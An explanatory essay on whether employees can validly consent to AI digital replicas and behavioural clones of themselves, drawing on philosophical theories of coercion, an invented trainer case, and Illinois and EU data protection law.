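# Can workers meaningfully consent to AI digital replicas of themselves when an employer asks?

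## What it means to replicate a worker

Employers can now use AI to replicate their workers. A company can film an employee for ten minutes, then generate videos in which they appear to say things they never said. It can also feed years of an employee's emails and documents into an AI system that answers questions roughly as the employee would. Companies usually ask the worker to sign something first. People disagree about whether this signature is real consent, because the employer asking for it also decides whether the worker keeps the job.

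A digital replica is a computer-generated voice or likeness that is recognisable as a real person and is used for work the person did not perform. Several US state laws use close variants of that definition. An employee clone is an AI system trained on an employee's messages, documents and decisions to reproduce how that person works. A replica of a sales manager, for example, has the manager's face and voice and reads out whatever script someone types. A clone of the same manager may have no face, but it answers a question about discounts as the manager probably would have.

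People use the phrase "digital twin" for both. Synthesia's *Create an Avatar*, a help page for video software, uses it for a talking likeness of the user. In MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, it means a small language model (a compact version of the AI behind chatbots) trained on one person's meetings, calls and documents. Monsanto (2025), in *What to expect when you're expecting digital twins*, quotes a report by the research firm Gartner in which the twin is a model that companies build to understand how employees will respond to a situation. The British MP Chi Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, proposed a bill in September 2026 that would ban simulating a person's appearance or "cognitive performance" without their explicit consent, though bills of this kind seldom become law.

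### Copying a face or a voice

Microsoft's *What is custom text to speech avatar* describes how to make a replica of a person with a product that companies buy to produce training material, product introductions and virtual sales staff. The company first films the person reading a consent statement. It then supplies at least ten minutes of video of them, ideally shot in a studio, because speaking rate, posture, gesture and lighting all affect the result. Microsoft's system trains a neural network on the video and, if the company wants one, a synthetic voice on the soundtrack. An operator can then generate new video by typing text. The system converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and the phonemes into audio. It then predicts how the person's lips would move with that audio and generates the video.

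Replicas can also be made from much less footage. Microsoft offers an avatar made from a single photograph. Customers used to wait weeks while Microsoft's staff made each one by hand, but Microsoft says customers can now make one themselves in hours. Synthesia's version needs one photograph and a consent video, with an optional voice sample, and is typically ready within minutes. Its older method uses one to five minutes of continuous footage and takes about a day.

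These methods copy different amounts of the person. The older Synthesia avatar repeats the exact gestures in the footage. A photograph contains no gestures, so the software generates the photo avatar's movement from the speech. Synthesia's *Personal Avatars from photo* warns users that the result will not match how they really move. Either avatar can speak more than seventy languages, including ones the person does not know, and the photo version can also change clothes and surroundings on request.

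Both companies require a consent video. Synthesia requires the person to record it live, and the face must match the one in the photograph or footage. This is a real protection against copying a stranger. It protects an employee less, because the video shows who the person is and that they agreed, but not what would have happened if they had refused. The person also agrees to have the avatar made before anyone has written most of the scripts it will read.

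Synthesia lets business customers send a colleague a link to create an avatar inside the customer's account. The colleague becomes the avatar's owner only by opening a Synthesia account with the email address that received the link, and the requester then loses access. An employee will often receive the link at a company address, which the employer controls.

Performers have dealt with such questions for longer than office staff. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), published by the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes two kinds of replica. An employment-based digital replica is made in connection with the performer's job on a production, for instance by scanning the actor on set. An independently created digital replica appears in a production that does not otherwise employ the performer. The employer owns the employment-based kind but cannot use it on another project unless the performer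 consents. An employer can therefore own a replica without having permission for every use of it, a distinction that also matters for office workers, whose recordings usually belong to the company.

### Copying a way of working

An employer can build a clone of a worker from what Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, calls behavioural traces, together with the emails, chats, code reviews and meeting transcripts that offices accumulate, without ever filming the worker.

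The best-documented tool for replicating a worker is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a free program from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that began as a way to keep a departing teammate's know-how. According to *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user names the person to replicate and supplies exports from workplace chat systems such as Slack or DingTalk, email archives, PDFs or screenshots. The program converts these into a common format and runs two sets of prompts on them. The first extracts how the person works, such as their standards, procedures and rules of thumb, and the second extracts how they deal with people, such as their tone, habits of expression and when they push back. The program saves the results of each set in a text file that anyone with access can read and edit. When someone calls on the "colleague", an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks using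 a language model) loads a file combining the two. If an answer doesn't sound like the person, a user can type something like "he would not say that", and the program stores the situation, the wrong response and the right one.

A workplace copy might review code the way a particular engineer does, checking authentication and input validation before lower-priority issues. The program writes instructions for an existing model rather than training a new one, so "trained on" is a loose phrase here, though other builders use it literally. QOSHE's *Could a digital twin make you into a 'superworker'?* (2026) describes "Digital Richard", a small language model that Richard Skellett has been building for three years from his own meetings, calls, documents and presentations.

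It is unclear how good such copies are. Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a generated file is a faithful model of anyone, and they do not test whether its output matches the person's judgement. They count 215 shared copies in the project's public gallery in May 2026, but treat that figure only as a sign of distribution. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes a more modest tool for its own staff, an agent that draws on the files and channels its user can open and replies to colleagues in Teams and Outlook, labelled as an agent. In one hour-long session it handled 158 questions, about 90 per cent of them satisfactorily. Microsoft is still exploring how to make it reflect an individual's working style, so for now it is closer to an assistant than to a clone.

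Some people want to be copied. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reports that chief executives upload their speeches, writings and meetings to start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus to get chatbots and video doubles that extend their reach. Skellett also chose to have a twin. Ordinary staff may not get to choose. In June 2026 the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily* opened a series on labour rights with a chatbot that introduced itself as the "digital avatar" of an employee who had already left the company, according to a translation that Sinocism published.

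Some Chinese workers have responded with technology of their own. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL going viral, someone released an "anti-distillation" tool that rewrites an employee's knowledge documents into correct but useless prose while the employee keeps the real expertise private. The tool drew more than four million views. People resort to sabotage when they have had no chance to refuse, or when they doubt that a refusal would be respected.

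A company using the Microsoft or Synthesia products needs the worker's cooperation to make a replica, because the worker has to agree and sit in front of a camera. A clone built from work messages doesn't require this, because the company already holds the messages. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer, notes that employers may regard those messages as corporate data, while employees see the data differently once it becomes a version of themselves. Clare Brennan (2026), in *AI 'digital Twins' In The Workplace*, adds that very few employment contracts mention AI systems trained on employee behaviour. Zhou and colleagues, who design such software, assume stronger consent and privacy rules for copies drawn from private relationships than for copies of coworkers.

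### What consent does

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's permission. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes this kind of consent as releasing others from duties they would otherwise owe. With replicas, the duty is roughly not to use someone's face to say things they haven't said. With clones, the duty is harder to name, since colleagues have always learned from one another's habits without asking.

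Consent also has a scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone doing something to them under a certain description. A man who lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer has not permitted the doctor to touch him for some other purpose. Likewise, an employee who agrees to appear in a fire-safety video has not agreed to appear in an advertisement.

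Writers on medical ethics, where the theory is most developed, usually give three conditions for valid consent: the person must have the capacity to make the decision, be informed about what they are agreeing to, and agree voluntarily, free from controlling interference. Nearly all adult workers have capacity, so the argument over replicas is about whether their consent is informed and voluntary.

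Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that, besides being competent and acting voluntarily, the person must understand what they are authorising. Other philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so someone who ignores a clear explanation is responsible for not understanding it. A new employee who signs a stack of onboarding forms unread has consented on the second account, if the forms were clear and there was time to read them, but not on the first.

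Which facts matter also depends on why consent is required. If the purpose is to protect people's interests, a replica that leaves the worker no worse off raises little concern. If the purpose is to give people the final say over certain parts of their lives, a harmless replica made without permission still wrongs them, much as a doctor wrongs a Jehovah's Witness by forcing a life-saving transfusion on them. If the purpose is to guard against coercion, deceit and exploitation, the first thing to examine is how the employer behaved when it asked.

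Whether consent is morally valid and whether a court will enforce the agreement are separate questions. In a contract dispute, a judge considers whether the parties made a binding agreement, and then whether a recognised defect, such as an improper threat, lets one of them out of it. A signature can pass that inquiry even if the signer felt cornered. A worker might also happily agree in conversation to appear as a replica, yet the agreement would be unenforceable if a statute required a written description of the uses. Medical consent ends when a patient changes their mind, however often they agreed before, whereas a contract ordinarily binds for its full term.

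### What an employer can do to someone who refuses

The usual American rule is at-will employment, which lets either side end the job at any time for any lawful reason. According to AllVoices' *At-Will Employment*, 49 states follow it, and only Montana requires just cause after a probationary period. Thomson Reuters' *At-will employment doctrine* reports that 42 states forbid firing someone for reasons that offend public policy, such as serving on a jury, organising a union, refusing to falsify reports or blowing the whistle. New York and Florida are among the eight that do not.

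Declining to become a digital replica is not among those examples. Unless a statute or a contract protects the refusal, an at-will employer can generally dismiss a worker for it, and can require agreement as a condition of getting or keeping the job. British workers have more protection. Brennan reads UK law to mean that refusing to help create a digital twin is unlikely to be a fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation, and that an employer who tries to force a worker to cooperate could face a claim for constructive dismissal, in which a worker resigns and argues that the employer's conduct drove them out.

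People who work for a company may be its employees or independent contractors, who run their own businesses and sell services to clients. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new test on 19 November, effective from 22 January 2027, for distinguishing the two under federal wage law and two related statutes. The test is whether the worker depends economically on the company. It gives most weight to who controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Actual practice counts for more than what the contract allows. Other federal laws and the states have their own tests, so the same person may be an employee for one purpose and a contractor for another.

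Economic dependence is also close to the main issue in debates about consent. A contractor with twenty clients who refuses one client's request for a replica may lose about a twentieth of their business. An employee, or a contractor with only one client, may lose their whole income by refusing.

### An invented example: the trainer

In this invented case, a staff trainer employed at will by an American company records videos that teach new employees how to do their jobs. Over the years, the company presents the trainer with three clauses.

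- Clause A arrives at hiring, among the other paperwork. It allows the company to make and use digital versions of the trainer "for any purpose", for ever.
- Clause B arrives mid-job. It names twelve videos, a fee and a one-year term, but a manager hints that refusal will cost the trainer work.
- Clause C is part of a severance agreement, the deal a company offers a departing employee. It grants the company permanent rights to the trainer's replica in return for four weeks' pay.

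Clause A is so broad that "digital versions" might cover both a clone built from the trainer's emails and a replica of their face. Clause B has the clearest wording of the three, and is the only one backed by an explicit threat. By the time of clause C, the trainer no longer has a job that the company can threaten, but may need the money badly. The terms of clause C resemble those in an anonymous, unverified Reddit post retold in Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee* (2026).

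There are four main views on whether signatures like these amount to consent. Some hold that a signed and paid agreement is enough, because an adult who knows the terms and takes the money has made a choice that others should respect. Others hold that consent given to an employer is rarely free, because a worker who needs the wage risks losing it by refusing. A third group thinks legal safeguards, such as specific terms, independent advice and protection for those who refuse, can make an individual worker's consent valid. A fourth thinks workers should consent collectively, through a union that can turn an employer down without any one member facing the consequences alone.

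## The view that a signed and paid agreement is enough

Suppose an employer will hire an applicant for a training job only if the applicant agrees to a digital replica. An applicant who refuses keeps everything they had before the offer. People who hold this view think the employer has added an option and taken none away, so an informed signature counts as consent.

The theory behind this view comes from older arguments about robbers, wages and medical research. It depends on telling threats from offers.

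### Threats and offers

The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the modern debate about coercion. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another out of doing something if the first credibly announces an unwelcome consequence for doing it and the second holds back partly to avoid that consequence. An employer who wants a replica is trying to prevent a refusal, and the consequence is that the worker loses the job.

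That description fits ordinary trade as well as robbery. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" and a mugger both attach an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money. Nozick therefore compares each proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. The mugger makes a threat because people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, while the travel agent makes an offer because people don't normally get free holidays.

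A job applicant who refuses a digital replica is without a job at that employer, just as they were before the employer asked. The employer has therefore made an offer under Nozick's test, and offers do not normally coerce. Hollywood hiring can work the same way, since SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that producers may refuse to hire performers who decline to be scanned.

Nozick did not think an applicant's desperation for work changed the answer. In a later discussion quoted in Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), he holds that a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that the people whose choices narrowed the worker's options all acted within their rights.

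The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues in *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject, that a proposal coerces only if it meets two conditions. The proposer must indicate that refusing will leave the person worse off than they ought to be, which usually means violating a right, and the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A penniless applicant may well meet the second condition but does not meet the first, because an applicant has no right to a particular job.

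Wertheimer (2014) argues in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, that a patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death has not been coerced, and neither has someone who takes an unpleasant job to support a family. He says the same of volunteers in a cholera vaccine trial who were paid $3,000 to drink a solution containing the pathogen and spend twelve days under supervision in hospital. The surgery example is hard to answer because, if having no good alternative invalidated consent, a dying patient could never authorise the operation that would save them.

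Many members of the committees that approve studies on human subjects disagree with Wertheimer. In a survey he conducted with three colleagues, about 82 per cent of members agreed that it is coercion when payment leaves people feeling that they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. About 65 per cent agreed that it is coercion when people take part for money and otherwise would not have. Wertheimer thinks both groups are confused, and he seems plainly right about the second, because by that standard it would be coercion to pay a teenager $20 to mow a lawn.

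Wertheimer does allow that money can undermine consent by distorting judgement. People may focus on the payment and overlook the drawbacks, or give too much weight to the near future. This matters for replicas, because the worker is paid once and the company may use their face for years. His remedy, though, would be to check whether the person has weighed the terms properly. On his view, someone who has done so and still wants the money has given valid consent.

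### Bargains that people already accept

Wertheimer lists coal mining, logging, commercial fishing, structural steel work, firefighting and soldiering, and asks whether taking part in research is any different. The same question applies to replicas. Societies let adults accept a higher risk of death in return for wages, and appearing in a synthetic training video is not physically dangerous. It seems odd to respect a logger's decision to take a dangerous job but doubt an employee's consent to a replica.

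Workers already sign agreements that resemble consent to a digital replica. Models and athletes license their images, sometimes for uses they will never see. Engineers often sign contracts that give their employer the rights to inventions they make at work, usually on a standard form and as a condition of employment. These contracts are more like a replica agreement than a modelling contract is, because the company acquires a product of the employee's thinking. Few people think that engineers as a class have failed to consent to these contracts.

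These comparisons support the first view, but they also show its limits. A logger who quits no longer faces the danger, whereas a replica can keep working after its subject leaves. A replica can also speak in the worker's voice, unlike an assigned patent. People accept the logging and patent bargains partly because the law limits what workers can sign away. American loggers cannot waive their employer's duty to follow safety rules, and California stops employers from claiming most inventions that employees make entirely on their own time with their own equipment.

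### What workers can gain

Replicas can also earn money for the people they copy. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes a woman who recorded for one day and now receives almost $5,000 a month from AI companies, at a time when AI is taking work from voiceover artists. Several customers can use a licensed voice at once, even though the performer can only be in one studio at a time. That could be worth a great deal to someone who is ill, caring for a child or near the end of a career.

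Her income is not typical of what people earn from such deals, because a skilled artist's voice is much scarcer than an ordinary face. *AI dramas need actors* (Vargas, 2026) describes Chinese platforms that pay people to license their faces for AI-generated dramas, and warns that the contracts may give them little protection once their likeness leaves the marketplace. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in 'Selling' Their Faces to AI* (2026) describes companies that promise high income in a short time and users who report few real gains.

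Poor returns do not defeat the economic argument, which requires only that some workers be better off for having the choice. A ban would take away the voice artist's income to protect other people from disappointing contracts. It would also stop the trainer from selling the use of a replica in twelve videos for a fair fee and spending the time saved on something else.

Writers on medical research have developed this point furthest, in defending payment for volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect. *Payment in challenge studies* applies Wertheimer's test and concludes that payment gives people another option and leaves them free to decline. It adds that exaggerated worries about coercion can lead to underpayment, and so to the exploitation the worriers want to prevent. *Compensation for cures* argues that if volunteers understand the risks, experts should not decide how much money is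 too much. But it accepts that desperation can invalidate consent, which Wertheimer would not grant.

The voice artist and the infected volunteers also differ from the trainer in that they deal with buyers rather than an employer. If the voice artist turns down an AI company, she loses that company's fee, but a trainer who turns down the employer may lose a salary that had nothing to do with replicas. The evidence that people profit from licensing themselves therefore supports a market in replicas better than it supports making a replica a condition of employment.

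### A law built on this view

Illinois allows employers to make a similar agreement a condition of employment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing, state the specific purpose and length of time, and obtain a "written release".

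Illinois law accepts informed written consent as a release and, in employment, also accepts "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer can therefore tell staff to sign or leave, and the signature still counts. Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022) has the same phrase and predates a 2024 amendment that added electronic signatures to the definition.

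The lawmakers wrote in their findings that people can change a compromised social security number but not their bodies, and have no recourse once their biometric data gets out. They still left employers free to require that data. Under this approach, a worker needs to know what the company is taking, why, and for how long, but the consent counts even if the worker could not comfortably have said no.

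Under the Act, a company still may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric data. Unlike the Act's ban on disclosure, this ban has no exception for people who consent. The company must also destroy the data once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater. Since the 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as a single violation.

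It is uncertain how far this applies to replicas. The definition excludes photographs and writing samples, so an employee clone built from emails falls outside it. Software that reproduces a face or voice may well create a face scan or voiceprint in the process, but a court would have to look at how the particular product works.

If the Act applies, the invented trainer's company could not rely on Clause A, which allows digital versions "for any purpose" and forever, because it gives no specific purpose or length of time. Clause B covers twelve videos for a one-year term. With the required notice about biometric data added, it would probably satisfy the Act, and the manager's hint that the trainer will lose work by refusing would not change that.

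### When the worker already has the job

Nozick's test gives the opposite results. The company presents clause A at hiring, so if the trainer had no job there before, refusing returns them to where they started, and the clause is an offer. It is a bad offer because nobody can say what they are agreeing to, but vagueness does not make it a threat. It becomes a threat if the company presents the form on the first morning, after the trainer has accepted the post and resigned from another one. By then the normal course of events includes the new job, and the company is proposing to take it away if the trainer refuses.

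When the manager proposes Clause B, the trainer already has work and can expect more next month. The manager hints that refusing would leave the trainer with less than this baseline, so the proposal is a threat by Nozick's test. The fee does not change this. Philosophers call a proposal that combines a reward for accepting with a penalty for refusing a "throffer". On the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts as a threat because the person who refuses ends up below the baseline.

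The company could still escape the charge of coercion if the trainer signed purely for the fee. Nozick's conditions require that avoiding the threatened loss be part of the person's reason for acting, so a trainer who was not influenced by the hint was not coerced by it. The signature alone does not show whether the hint influenced the trainer.

The other is that the manager was giving a warning. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) discusses Nozick's example of an employer who says the business will close if its workers vote for a union. The employer is warning the workers if he would prefer to close after a union win and says so only to inform them. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits to closing to discourage them from unionizing. Nozick's hard case is an employer who would prefer to close after a union win but announces this in the hope of changing votes. A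 manager might truthfully tell a trainer that the company is moving to synthetic videos and will have less filming next year. That is a warning if filming will shrink whatever the trainer signs, but a threat if the company would cut the trainer's hours so that refusing means losing pay.

Defenders of the first view can reply that the trainer is employed at will, so the company never promised any work next month. It could end the job today and offer it again tomorrow with clause B attached. The trainer has no right to the future work, so on Wertheimer's test they lose nothing they were entitled to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related objection to Nozick's baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they normally are, yet has only made a less attractive offer. The company may likewise have only made the trainer a less attractive job offer.

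Defenders can also apply the same argument to workers. An employee who says "pay me more or I'll leave" is proposing to make the employer worse off than in the normal course of events. If changing the terms of a continuing relationship were always coercion, that employee would be coercing the employer.

Zimmerman discusses a case from Nozick that is much like the trainer's. A drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, then one day demands the $20 and also that the addict perform some disagreeable task. The supplier has no duty to provide the drug, and morally ought not to. When what normally happens differs from what ought to happen, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The addict would prefer the usual arrangement, so Nozick still counts the demand as a threat. The trainer would also prefer the usual arrangement.

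The handout rejects Nozick's verdict and says the supplier has only changed the terms of an offer, like a baker raising the price of bread. Zimmerman's answer about prices is better. He thinks a new price is merely unattractive if the customer can get a better one elsewhere, whatever the seller used to charge. He also thinks a proposal coerces only when refusing is considerably worse than complying, though he admits nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. Asking for a raise is therefore usually not coercive, since most companies can replace an employee who leaves. For the same reason, the at-will reply works well for a trainer with other offers but badly for one without them.

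A proposal can be a threat rather than an offer even if the person making it never promised anything. Zimmerman borrows the example of a donor who has supported a college for years and says the money will stop unless the college admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and the demand may be just, but the threat is still coercive. By the same reasoning, a company that owes the trainer no future work can still force a signature by threatening to withhold that work.

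A defender who follows Wertheimer can accept the word "threat" but deny that this kind of threat invalidates consent. Kiener, in *Coercion*, contrasts "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", which many philosophers do not regard as coercive, with "Sleep with me or I will fire you", which they do. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what the employer demands. Some philosophers add that threatening to do something one is entitled to do can be illegitimate when the threat is tied to the wrong demand. A blackmailer, for instance, may be entitled to report a crime but not to demand money for keeping quiet.

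So the at-will reply leaves open whether a replica is something an employer may demand under threat of dismissal. On Wertheimer's view, answering that takes a moral judgement. In the Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), he argues that philosophers can include moral judgements in the definition of coercion or add them afterwards, but cannot decide which agreements are valid without them. A judge deciding whether clause B was signed under duress faces a similar choice, but has legal rules as a guide.

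The demand is fairly close to the trainer's existing job. The company already pays the trainer to record instructional videos, and clause B covers twelve of them for a year. If the company told a payroll clerk to let it use their face in advertisements or be dismissed, it would be asking for something the clerk never took on. Clause A could cover either use, so imposing it on existing staff by threatening their jobs would be the hardest demand to defend.

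Defenders could give up the hint in clause B without weakening their position much. If the company offered the fee and guaranteed that the trainer's present work would continue either way, refusing would leave the trainer no worse off on Nozick's baseline or on Wertheimer's. The company would then have to pay enough to make the trainer want to sign.

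## The view that consent to an employer is rarely free

A company could promise a trainer that refusing a replica will have no consequences, and the trainer might still sign out of worry. Managers will keep deciding pay, shifts and redundancies for years, and an employee can seldom prove that an old refusal influenced any of those decisions. Some people think this dependence undermines consent even when nobody makes a threat. Philosophers and lawyers have defended this view against Nozick's baseline test, and European regulators have written it into rules.

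### Where the employer's power comes from

The American legal scholar Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that protecting property is coercive, because the government forces everyone except the owner to leave it alone, even if they would have used it peacefully. He was replying to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government exposes people to little coercion if it mostly protects property, enforces contracts and prevents deception.

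Hale then considers a person who owns nothing and turns down every job. They have to eat, but all the food belongs to somebody, and taking it is illegal. To grow food or make goods to sell, they would need land or equipment that also belongs to someone else. Owners can lift these prohibitions, but usually only for people who pay them or work for them. Hale concludes that property law, as much as hunger, drives people into wage work.

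Nozick's test takes the applicant's joblessness as given. Hale asks why the applicant needs the job so badly and points partly to legal rules that a legislature could have written differently.

He also objects to tests of coercion that depend on rights or duties, as Wertheimer's later did. Suppose a driver says, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care not to hit you." Most people would call that a threat, because drivers have a duty to take care. But if a demand is coercive only when someone threatens to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If the duty is a moral one, the reasoning is circular, since people call the pressure coercive because they think it wrong, then condemn it as coercive. Wertheimer could accept much of this, since he openly relies on moral judgements, but the objection weakens the at-will reply that the company never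 owed the trainer the work.

Hale's definition of coercion is too broad to show that the trainer's signature is invalid. On his account, someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is giving in to the owner's power to withhold them, and workers coerce employers by threatening to quit. He writes that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". If nearly every income comes from coercion, something else must be wrong with a replica request for the worker's consent to be invalid.

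Hale describes the power to withhold labour, land or equipment as a weapon that the law helps to distribute. On this account, a statute that stopped employers from dismissing people who refuse a replica would shift bargaining power to workers, but it would not introduce coercion into a bargain that was free of it. Property law already favours the employer, because a worker who leaves cannot take the recordings and emails away.

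Hale's argument is popular again. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?*, a blog post critical of the argument, both progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now use it against capitalism.

### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman accepts more of the baseline test than Hale does. He agrees that most wage proposals are offers, because workers would rather have them than not. But he argues that offers can be coercive.

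Zimmerman starts from another of Nozick's examples. A slave-owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. Compared with the normal course of events this is an offer, yet it seems coercive. Nozick explains this by switching to a moral baseline, on which nobody should be beating the slave at all. Zimmerman thinks this is the wrong kind of explanation. He argues that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that a test based on prior rights turns an argument about freedom into one about justice.

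He keeps the ordinary baseline and adds a second comparison, with a different starting position that the person would strongly prefer. A slave, for example, would much rather be free. On his account, a wage offer is coercive if a starting position that workers would strongly prefer is technologically and economically feasible, and capitalists prevent them from having it.

The second condition matters most for replicas, and Zimmerman illustrates it with two factory owners. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a terrible job as his alternative to starvation. The other owns the only other factory on the island, finds the man stranded and offers him an equally terrible job. Both exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper took away his chance of better work on the mainland. This also explains why a dying patient with no good alternative can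 consent to surgery, since the surgeon did not cause the illness.

In the trainer's case, the better starting position is the same job without the replica clause. This is clearly feasible, since companies filmed their trainers for decades without making replicas of them. It is harder to say whether the employer prevents it. A company that only prefers applicants who sign looks like the second factory owner. If it also enforces a contract that bars the trainer from working for competitors, or agrees with other employers that they will all insist on the clause, it looks more like the kidnapper. Zimmerman's examples of prevention include breaking unions, lobbying for laws that weaken them and threatening to move plants to places without them.

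In 1983 the legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander objected that Zimmerman's account would make every wage offer coercive, since capitalists could always hand all their capital to the workers, workers would prefer that, and owners prevent it by refusing. Zimmerman answered that two elements of his account block this result, but conceded that he had not discussed either enough. His distinction between preventing something and merely not providing it does seem to help, since an owner who keeps what he has is closer to the second factory owner than to the kidnapper. It helps less in real labour markets, where it is often unclear which of the two an employer is doing.

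His test also requires someone to be at fault, and in a market with many employers there may be no such person. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kind of unfreedom that fits this situation. Suppose ten trainers are looking for work and only three employers in their field do not ask for a replica. Any one trainer is free to apply to those three, but not all ten can work there, so the group lacks a choice that each trainer may have.

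### Having enough options

Joseph Raz gave a different account of freedom in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that an autonomous person is partly the author of their own life. According to Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz thought this requires the capacity to make the choices that shape one's life, an adequate number of significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

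Raz illustrated inadequate options with two invented people who make choices all day. One is a man stuck in a pit with enough food, whose choices are all trivial, such as whether to eat now or later. The other is a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes has to be about staying alive.

The baseline test measures what a proposal changes, whereas Raz's second condition concerns the options the person already had. An employer's proposal might leave an applicant no worse off even though the applicant's every decision is about next month's rent. Raz's account of autonomy also requires independence. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this account, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* and often read as a theory of the individual, is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have noticed. On that reading, it matters who is asking for the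 replica and what power they hold over the worker.

Raz, though, was describing what makes a life autonomous, not what makes consent valid. The dying patient validly consents to the operation even though it is the only tolerable option. Raz's theory gives a society good reason to offer workers more options, but showing that a worker's consent does not count requires a further claim about the relationship between worker and employer. European data protection law makes such a claim.

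### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including the video of a trainer's face, voice recordings and emails that might go into an employee clone. An organisation must have one of six legal grounds to use such information, including consent. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what the person wants. Recital 43, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the articles, adds that consent should not be a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation.

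The recital gives public authorities as its example and does not mention employers, which regulators added. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators, had been sceptical of employees' consent since 2001. Its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) concludes that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", and that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal ground for most uses of staff data. The regulators meant this to cover freelancers as well as people with employment contracts.

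The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party and kept its position. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the Board says an employee is unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request for consent without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". The guidelines are not binding law, but they set out how the regulators who enforce the GDPR interpret it.

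Under the guidelines, unlike the baseline test, reasonable fear can be enough to make consent unfree, even if the employer threatened nobody. The guidelines also cover "current or future employees". Nozick's verdict on clause A depended on whether the company presented it before or after hiring the trainer, but European regulators would distrust the signature in both cases. The employer also has to prove that the worker was free to refuse, so the worker does not have to prove that anyone applied pressure.

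Article 7(4) weakens clause A further. If an organisation makes a contract depend on consent to a use of data that is not necessary for the contract, regulators presume that the consent was not free. A company can employ a trainer without a right to make digital versions of them, so a trainer who had to sign clause A to get the job has probably not given valid consent. The Illinois statute, by contrast, accepts a release signed as a condition of employment.

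Clause A would also fail for vagueness because it covers use "for any purpose." People must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another, and the regulators reject even narrower phrases, such as "future research," as too broad.

### When an employee's consent does count

The EDPB does accept consent from employees in "exceptional circumstances", when they will face no adverse consequences whether or not they agree. Its example, which is close to the subject of replicas, is a film crew shooting in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does mind gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until filming ends and is not penalized.

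Employees in the example can consent freely because the employer has arranged a real alternative in advance. The trainer's company could do the same for clause B by letting anyone who refuses the replica record the same twelve videos in the ordinary way, for the same salary. It would also have to drop the manager's hint about lost work. But an equivalent job may cost more to provide than an equivalent desk. If the company wants replicas so that it can stop filming people, it has nothing comparable to offer someone who refuses.

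An employer probably could not show that consent was free by pointing out that other companies still film their trainers. The EDPB rejects a similar argument from businesses that make customers accept extra uses of their data and point to a competitor that does not. Under that argument, a person's freedom would depend on what other companies offer.

### The right to withdraw

Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. It must also carry no penalty. The EDPB gives the example of a phone app that works less well once the user withdraws permission to collect movement data. It concludes that the original consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. A worker who willingly agreed to a replica but would lose work by changing their mind is in much the same position.

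The right to withdraw consent is especially valuable for replicas because the worker agrees before most of the scripts exist. A trainer may agree to a replica that explains fire exits and later find it announcing redundancies. The company needs fresh consent if its purposes change, but withdrawal lets the trainer stop the replica without arguing about what the original purpose covered. An employee who signed in the first week of a job can also reconsider once they know the company better.

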